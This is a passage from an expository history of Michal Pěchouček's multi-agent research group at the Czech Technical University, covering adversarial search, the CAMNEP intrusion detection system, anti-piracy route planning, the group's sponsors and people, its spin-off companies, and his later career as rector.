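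Because the agents agree on these exits in advance, they do not all have to replan after a breakdown. In *Relaxation of Social Commitments in Multi-Agent Dynamic Environment*, Vokřínek, Komenda and Pěchouček (2009) argue that this makes plans more robust, and they focus on relaxing the time interval in which an agent must act. The research group also compared ways of dropping commitments in overloaded scenarios. Pěchouček mentions this experiment in the lecture but gives no figures. He adds that nobody had yet worked out a general formal link between commitments and planning.

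### Searching only the moves that serve a goal

An opponent makes no promises, so a planner has to consider everything it might do. The usual tool is a game tree, which branches at each turn into all the possible moves. The minimax algorithm searches this tree for two players with opposed interests, and an extension called maxⁿ handles several players whose interests only partly conflict.

Trees of this kind grow too fast for military or security problems, in which each player moves many units at once. Five units with four actions each have 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions per move. Six moves lead to about 10¹⁸ positions, and a plan may need more than six moves before anything important happens.

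Lisý, Bošanský and colleagues (2009), in *Goal-Based Adversarial Search*, cut the tree by assuming that units pursue recognisable goals. A goal has two parts: a condition that determines when it makes sense, and a procedure that produces the actions leading to it. For instance, a truck that is not full may adopt the goal of loading goods, and the procedure then finds the way to the depot and loads them. The search works as follows:

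1. While every unit has a goal, the program simply simulates their actions, without branching.
2. When a unit finishes its goal, the program makes one branch for each goal that the unit could sensibly adopt next.
3. At the chosen depth, it scores the resulting position separately for each player.
4. Working back up the tree, it assumes that each unit took the goal that was best for its owner.

A long drive across the map therefore takes simulation time but adds no branches to the tree. The program can prune the tree further if it knows how a particular opponent behaves. For example, if a rival never uses temporary stores, the program can ignore the goal of loading goods from one.

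The test game was a relief operation in an unstable country, with a government, a humanitarian organisation and separatists as players. In the small version, a police unit had to protect food and explosives shipments from a gangster who could starve a city, build a bomb or try to take over a second city. Lisý and colleagues compared goal-based search with exhaustive search on 450 positions from 30 runs of the game.

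| Measure | Exhaustive search | Goal-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Positions examined, six moves ahead | Over 27 million | 208 |
| Units whose choices it explored | Police and gangster | All five |
| Choices with the best possible value | 100% by definition | 88.1% |

The two searches chose different first actions in 47% of cases, but many of these actions were equally good. The average loss was 9.4% of the gap between the best and worst available values. Goal-based search sometimes chose the worst action, but only when the choice made little difference.

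The method's search tree still grows exponentially when units have several goals to choose from. Adding trucks with only one possible goal increased the tree linearly, while adding police units with four goals each made it grow much faster. On a larger map with 2,574 locations, Lisý and colleagues estimated that an optimised program could look 18 moves ahead with seven units, but only 10 with nine.

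These results depend on the list of goals, which the researchers wrote by hand before running the tests and so did not tailor to the results. However, both searches used the same scoring functions for the players, so the 88.1% figure measures how well one program approximates another. It does not measure how the program would fare against a person with a goal not on the list.

### Detectors that check one another

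In network security, the attacker's goals are usually hidden and the defender has to start from traces in the traffic. The group worked on this problem with Masaryk University in Brno in a US Army-funded project called Cooperative Adaptive Mechanism for Network Protection (CAMNEP). Its system uses only summaries of connections, including the addresses, ports and amount of data, so it can also analyse encrypted traffic.

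Programs that look for unusual traffic can catch new kinds of attack, but they raise many false alarms. Since legitimate connections vastly outnumber attacks, even a low rate of false alarms can make such a program useless. Rehák, Pěchouček and colleagues (2008), in *CAMNEP*, therefore combined four existing detection methods instead of inventing a fifth. Each method belongs to an agent, and the agents reach a joint opinion in three stages:

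1. Each agent gives every connection an anomaly score between 0 and 1 and shares it with the others.
2. Each agent groups similar connections and keeps a trust value for each group. It updates these values with the scores from all the agents, and a score counts most for the groups closest to the connection.
3. Each agent reads off a trust value for every connection, and the system averages the agents' values.

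The agents filter out errors by measuring similarity in different ways. If one detector wrongly flags harmless connections, the other agents' models will probably scatter them among several trusted groups, where the bad scores have little effect. The connections of a real attack tend to fall into the same group in most models, and the trust value of that group drops. The groups also keep scores from earlier traffic, so a single odd reading does little damage. This method may miss small attacks, which Rehák and colleagues accepted because they wanted to warn operators about large events.

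In one test, the researchers put a monitoring probe at the gateway of a university campus and scanned a computer there for open services amid ordinary traffic. The scan was the only event that all three agents shown in the results rated below 0.5 for trust. One of the agents, working alone, had also given low ratings to file sharing, heavy web use and some ordinary servers.

A shorter conference paper by Rehak, Pechoucek and colleagues (2008), also titled *CAMNEP*, covers a wider range of attacks. The system consistently detected those with more than 400 connections in five minutes, about 1% of the traffic. On half an hour of real traffic, it did slightly better than an experienced administrator, who needed more than a day to analyze it. For both, about half of the reported incidents, from a total of 17, were false alarms.

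The combined system made about a tenth as many errors as the single methods when errors were counted by traffic source. It also raised half as many false alarms as a plain average of the anomaly scores, and found more attacks. The comparison with the average is the fairer test of the trust models because it separates their effect from the benefit of having several detectors. It suggests that the models helped, although half an hour of traffic is a small sample and the researchers had no independent record of which connections were hostile.

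CAMNEP's agents cooperate against an attacker but don't reason about what the attacker will do next. In 2009, Pěchouček described anticipating an adversary as a research challenge and called for detection systems that also use game theory to do it.

### Ships, pirates and unpredictable routes

The group applied game theory most visibly to piracy off Somalia. *Agents vs. Pirates* (Jakob, Vaněk and colleagues, 2012) cites 194 reported attacks by Somali pirates in the first nine months of 2011, with 24 ships hijacked and 400 crew members taken hostage. The researchers treated shipping as a multi-agent system because it has no central authority and its participants have shared, competing or hostile interests.

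Their simulation represents thousands of merchant ships, pirate vessels and warships. Each vessel switches between states such as moving, attacking and patrolling, and some states involve more complex reasoning, such as planning a route around danger. The researchers used data about trade between ports, ship movements, weather, pirate bases and past attacks. They checked simulated routes against satellite tracks, traffic density against shipping maps, and simulated attacks against real incidents.

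The simulation let Jakob and colleagues compare anti-piracy measures, most of which have drawbacks. A recommended corridor helps navies protect ships but also helps pirates find them. Ships that travel in groups can watch out for one another, but the faster ones may have to slow down. Escorted convoys are very effective but need many warships. Finding the best combination of measures was too hard, so they optimised the measures one at a time in simplified models and checked the results in the full simulation.

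One measure not yet in use was to make routes unpredictable. The simplest way is to spread ships evenly, but pirates can exploit that if some waters suit them better. As an invented example, suppose there are two routes and the pirate can watch only one. On the northern route the pirate attacks every ship that passes, while on the southern one half of them slip by. If ships divide evenly, the pirate waits in the north and attacks half of all traffic. If only a third of the ships go north, the pirate attacks a third of the traffic wherever it waits:

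north: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3; south: 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The group modelled the real problem in the same way, as a game in which the ship and the pirate each choose a route and one side's gain is the other's loss. The program can't compare every route because there are too many, so it searches incrementally. A standard method of this kind, the double-oracle algorithm, starts with a few routes for each side and solves that small game. It then adds each side's best reply to the other's strategy in that solution, and repeats until neither side has a better reply. Jakob and colleagues report that game-theoretic routing cut the attack rate by up to half compared with basic randomisation. This best case depends on pirates choosing their positions as the model predicts.

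Vaněk, Jakob and colleagues (2013), in *Agent-based model of maritime traffic in piracy-affected waters*, used the simulation to design corridors for the Indian Ocean. They found that the success of a corridor in the narrow Gulf of Aden did not carry over directly to open water.

In *Bi-objective maritime route planning in pirate-infested waters*, Vaněk, Hrstka and colleagues (2015) turned to advice for a single voyage. Their planner divides the Indian Ocean into a network of short legs and gives each leg a duration and a risk, using a NATO map of pirate activity and data on weather. It then looks for the voyage with the lowest total of

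cost = a × duration + b × risk,

where the weights a and b express how much time a shipper will give up for safety. The search method is A*, which AgentFly's route planner also used in a modified form. It guarantees the best route for the given network, map and weights. The researchers computed all the transit voyages between the relevant points in the area and offered the planner to the public as a web service, which asked only for a start time, an origin and a destination.

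This planner takes the pirate risk map as a fixed input, much like bad weather, so it does not model how pirates might move if many ships followed its routes. The routing game includes an opponent who responds, but its sea is much less detailed. Shippers face the trade-off that the planner calculates. *Dangerous Waters*, a later economic study of more than 25 million voyages, found that ships avoid places with known pirate encounters, and that the longer routes significantly increase fuel and labour costs.

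### Attack graphs and private facts

The group applied similar reasoning to computer networks. Pěchouček's Czech Technical University page lists a 2012 game-theoretic model for choosing honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers. It also lists *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games*, which Durkota, Lisý and colleagues published in 2016. An attack graph maps the sequences of steps an intruder could take from an entry point to a valuable machine. A game built on such a graph lets the defender choose protections based on the attacker's likely response, which CAMNEP's detectors could not do.

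*Privacy-Concerned Multiagent Planning* (2016), by Tožička, Jakubův and colleagues, addresses planning between partners who keep some facts from each other. In 2009, Pěchouček had listed such partly trusting groups among the settings that Durfee's scheme did not support. Even if a partner leaves a fact out of its messages, an observer such as one of the group's meta-agents may infer it from a refusal.

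## Sponsors, students and companies up to 2026

American military research offices paid for much of this work on opponents and partly trusted partners. The CV at the end of Pěchouček's 2009 lecture lists 17 projects for the US Air Force, Army and Navy from 1999 onwards, nearly all with him as principal investigator. A December 2008 seminar notice from the Czech Technical University, *Research and Prototyping of Intelligent Agent Technology*, counts 19, but includes work for the FAA.

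| Sponsor | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | 1999–2008 | Relief coalitions, agents out of contact, drone traffic, planning against opponents |
| US Navy | 2003–2008 | Meta-reasoning, adjustable autonomy, robot coordination |
| US Army | 2004–2009 | Reflective agents, team planning, intrusion detection |
| FAA | By 2008 to at least 2013 | Air traffic and its controllers |
| NASA (subcontract) | 2003 | Finding the causes of faults in a hydrogen plant |
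| European Commission | 2000–2008 | Factory planning, supply chains, contracts between firms |
| Denso | 2005–2007 | Diagnosing faults in vehicle electronics |
| Cadence | 2006 | Modelling design work with A-globe |
| BAE Systems | 2007–2008 | Collision avoidance tested in AgentFly |
| Czech Science Foundation | Listed in 2016 | Research projects at the center |
| Czech Interior Ministry | Three years to 2025 | Robots and drones that guard industrial sites |

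The CV gives no amounts, but it shows that some of the Army money went to subcontracts with Masaryk University for intrusion detection and the University of Edinburgh for team planning.

The subjects divide fairly neatly by the sponsor's continent. European projects dealt with factories and with firms that trade with one another, while the American offices paid for work on coalitions, unmanned aircraft and adversaries. But the subjects that moved between sponsors probably owe a good deal to the researchers who kept proposing them. Meta-reasoning appears first in an Air Force project of 2002–2003 and then in two Navy projects that ran until 2008. The Air Force funded work on adversarial behaviour, followed by the Army and then the Air Force again.

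Sponsors had a clearer influence on the form of the work. In the 2009 lecture, Pěchouček complained that potential users did not tell researchers what their problems were, and that researchers failed to convince users of the value of basic research. His remedy was to build large simulations, such as AgentFly, where both sides could see the methods in use. The group moved away from free flight because the FAA was interested in controllers' workload. Šišlák says the developers discussed the controller model at length with American controllers and watched them work.

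The research covered military missions as well as relief operations and shipping. The Czech Technical University's publication list includes *Autonomous UCAV Coordination in Dynamic Search and Destroy Missions* (2012), about unmanned combat aircraft, and *Simulated Multi-robot Tactical Missions in Urban Warfare* (2013). In a 2016 university press release, *Na Fakultě elektrotechnické ČVUT v Praze vzniklo nové vědecké centrum*, Pěchouček named the collaboration with the US defence forces, one of the largest in Central Europe, among the successes he wanted to build on.

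The group won most of its awards for systems and applications. It received a prize for system innovation from the Cooperative Information Agents workshop in 2004 and the CTU rector's award for research teams in 2005. In 2006 it won the award for best industrial and applied paper at the main agents conference, an award sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A-globe's developers won the main prize of the Engineering Academy of the Czech Republic in 2007.

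### The people

Pěchouček headed the group and wrote papers with all the researchers named below, which makes them his colleagues but not necessarily his students.

David Šišlák, the chief architect of AgentFly and A-globe, received his doctorate in artificial intelligence and biocybernetics in 2010. The Czech Society for Cybernetics and Informatics named his dissertation the best of that year. In 2014 he was a senior research scientist at the center and taught courses on software architecture and unmanned vehicles. He, Pěchouček, Přemysl Volf, Vladimír Mařík and P. Losiewicz share a 2013 US patent on planning collision-free flights. Volf, who worked with him on most of the air-traffic papers, was chief executive of AgentFly Technologies in 2025, according to CANSO.

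Jiří Vokřínek stayed at the university, where he is an associate professor. His staff page, *doc. Ing. Jiří Vokřínek, Ph.D*, shows how the early questions about dividing up work carried over to road transport. In 2015 he, Kalina and Mařík published a method in which delivery vehicles negotiate over customers who must be served within set hours. It beat the earlier agent-based methods it could be compared with, but did slightly worse than the best conventional algorithms. Reporting this was unusually frank for the field, because a central program can also solve the delivery problem. His 2026 papers still deal with vehicle routing, now partly with neural networks. In 2025 he and Arti Bandhana surveyed AI in manufacturing and found its potential underused, much as Pěchouček and Mařík had found for agents in 2008.

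Antonín Komenda worked with Vokřínek on social commitments and then on repairing plans that several agents share. In 2025 they co-authored another paper, on pricing for electric-car charging stations. The university records it under its Artificial Intelligence Center.

Michal Čáp worked on route planning for teams of robots. In 2015 he, Vokřínek and Kleiner studied robots that can receive new destinations at any time. Each robot plans around the other robots' existing routes. They proved that a robot will always find a collision-free route if the layout of possible destinations meets a certain condition, a kind of guarantee that the Škoda Auto planner lacked. The computing time grows only with the square of the number of robots, and journeys were up to 48% faster than under a method that resolves each collision locally. The Czech Technical University later called Čáp a former colleague and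 overseas collaborator when it reported his newspaper interview about self-driving trucks.

Viliam Lisý and Branislav Bošanský moved from goal-based search to exact methods for games in which players cannot see everything. In 2014 they published a double-oracle algorithm for such games with Pěchouček and Christopher Kiekintveld. It was related to the algorithm used to choose routes for merchant ships. Bošanský was still writing with Pěchouček about such games in 2018. Lisý is now an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science. The Czech Technical University's *The Czech AI Factory Is Launching* presents him as a lead figure in a project to give Czech companies and public bodies access to computing infrastructure for AI.

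### Three companies

Pěchouček co-founded the companies Cognitive Security, AgentFly and Blindspot Solutions, according to the Czech Technical University's *Avast appoints CTU professor Michal Pěchouček as Chief Technology Officer* (2019). Larger firms bought Cognitive Security and Blindspot Solutions, and AgentFly still operates as AgentFly Technologies.

Cognitive Security was the company closest to CAMNEP, the intrusion detection system on which Martin Rehák was first author. The Prague company sold software that analysed network behaviour in real time to find advanced threats. Cisco, the American maker of network equipment, completed its purchase of Cognitive Security on 25 February 2013, when the company had 28 people (Cisco, 2013). Cisco planned to combine the product with its own worldwide threat data, so that one set of rules could control defences across a customer's network. When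 it announced the deal, Cisco credited the science that Cognitive Security had received from CTU through a joint research programme.

The purchase brought some money back to the university. In September 2013, Cisco (2013) and CTU agreed on a programme under which the university could submit proposals for nearly €500,000 in cybersecurity research funding over five years. Pěchouček later directed Cisco's research and development center for AI and computer security, then worked on strategy for its security business. The sale is good evidence that a large buyer valued the technology and the people behind it, but it does not establish how well the product detected attacks.

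AgentFly Technologies began as a start-up of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering in 2010. CzechInvest lists its main partners as the US Air Force's research laboratory, the FAA, NASA, a NATO industrial group and the research offices of the US Navy and Army. Nearly all of these had already funded Pěchouček's group, so the company seems to have kept the group's sponsors as well as its software. Its work now goes well beyond simulation. *AgentFly Technnologies s.r.o*, a profile by the Czech defence industry association AOBP, mentions industrial inspection robots, tactical control of unmanned systems and operation under electronic warfare.

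AgentFly Technologies and the faculty recently worked together again. The Czech Technical University's *Autonomní roboty a drony společně chrání kritickou infrastrukturu* (2025) describes their system for guarding large industrial sites, funded by the Interior Ministry. The company led the project and supplied drones with a docking station that changes a battery in two minutes, while the faculty's robotics laboratory built ground robots that find their way without satellite navigation. The partners tested the equipment at sites of the fuel company ČEPRO and of the state material reserves. Milan Rollo, who led the company's part and had earlier worked on the group's drones, said the main difficulty was weather, such as fog and ice on the propellers. The ministry has agreed to fund a follow-up project on this problem, so the system is not yet a finished product.

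Blindspot Solutions develops AI for industry and is connected to the agent research more through people than through any one program. Its other known co-founder, Ondřej Vaněk, worked on the piracy simulation and spent time at the University of Southern California. The Adastra Group, a data and AI company, bought Blindspot in 2017, and Vaněk later managed Adastra's AI teams.

### From agents to artificial intelligence

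By 2014 the Agent Technology Center had moved from the Department of Cybernetics to the Department of Computer Science. In August 2016 the faculty announced its successor, the Artificial Intelligence Center, with 35 researchers and doctoral students. Pěchouček said at the time that the group's work now went far beyond multi-agent systems. The new center had a research group for each of its subjects, including game theory, machine learning, drones, transport and cybersecurity. The Czech Technical University listed Cisco, Google, Foxconn and Procter & Gamble as funders, along with American agencies and European projects.

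The Czech Technical University (2025) dates the center to 2000, while the university's *About group* gives 2001. Both dates must refer to the original agent group, since the center's present name dates from 2016. The center has doubled in size since then, to more than 70 people and nearly 30 projects, and Škoda Auto is again among its industrial partners. Its summary of its research areas on the university's website covers game theory, robotics, planning, machine learning, optimization, cybersecurity and smart mobility, but no longer lists multi-agent systems separately.

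### Avast and the rectorate

In September 2019 Pěchouček became chief technology officer of Avast, a Czech cybersecurity company. He kept his professorship and continued to run the center. Three other AI scientists from the university joined Avast with him and kept one day a week for teaching and doctoral students. Avast was already funding a joint laboratory that Pěchouček had set up at CTU earlier that year. According to his biography on the center's website, *Michal Pěchouček*, he remained in the post until 2024, later at Avast's successor, Gen.

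On 22 October 2025 the university's senate elected him rector in the first round, with 28 votes, over a vice-rector and the dean of his own faculty. President Petr Pavel appointed him in January 2026, and his four-year term began on 1 February. The Czech Technical University (2026) reports that he wanted closer work with industry and more start-ups and spin-offs. He soon brought back Vaněk, who had been away for thirteen years, as chief AI officer. In an interview with the Czech Technical University (2026), Vaněk described the job as spreading the use of AI in teaching, administration and research fields outside AI.

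CTU has so far turned little of its research into companies. *ČVUT chce být českým Stanfordem* (Brejlová, June 2026), a news article, quotes the vice-rector Jakub Nešetřil, who counts nine spin-offs in the university's history, six of them in the preceding twelve months. Munich's technical university, which he takes as a model, produces 100 to 150 start-ups a year. Pěchouček's group had a part in three companies before 2018, so either those are CTU's only earlier spin-offs or the university counts only firms with a formal tie to it.

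Pěchouček and Nešetřil want founders to leave the university if a company requires it. Pěchouček told Brejlová that successful founders had to risk everything at some point, and that a part-time university job works against that. He himself has worked at CTU since 1998, keeping his academic post while he co-founded companies and later while he worked for Avast. His career is consistent with his advice if other people ran the companies from day to day, but it then supports having professors as co-founders more than it supports leaving the university, as he recommends to others.

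Hronová (2026) reports in *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další* that Pěchouček is also involving business more closely in running the university, which worries some Czech academics. His new industrial council has nineteen members, including Ondřej Vlček, who was chief executive of Avast when it hired Pěchouček. In November, Mareš (2026) described plans for a university incubator inspired by Munich's in *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců*. Nešetřil expects projects to take about seven years to grow into independent, profitable companies. Pěchouček's term as rector ends in January 2030.
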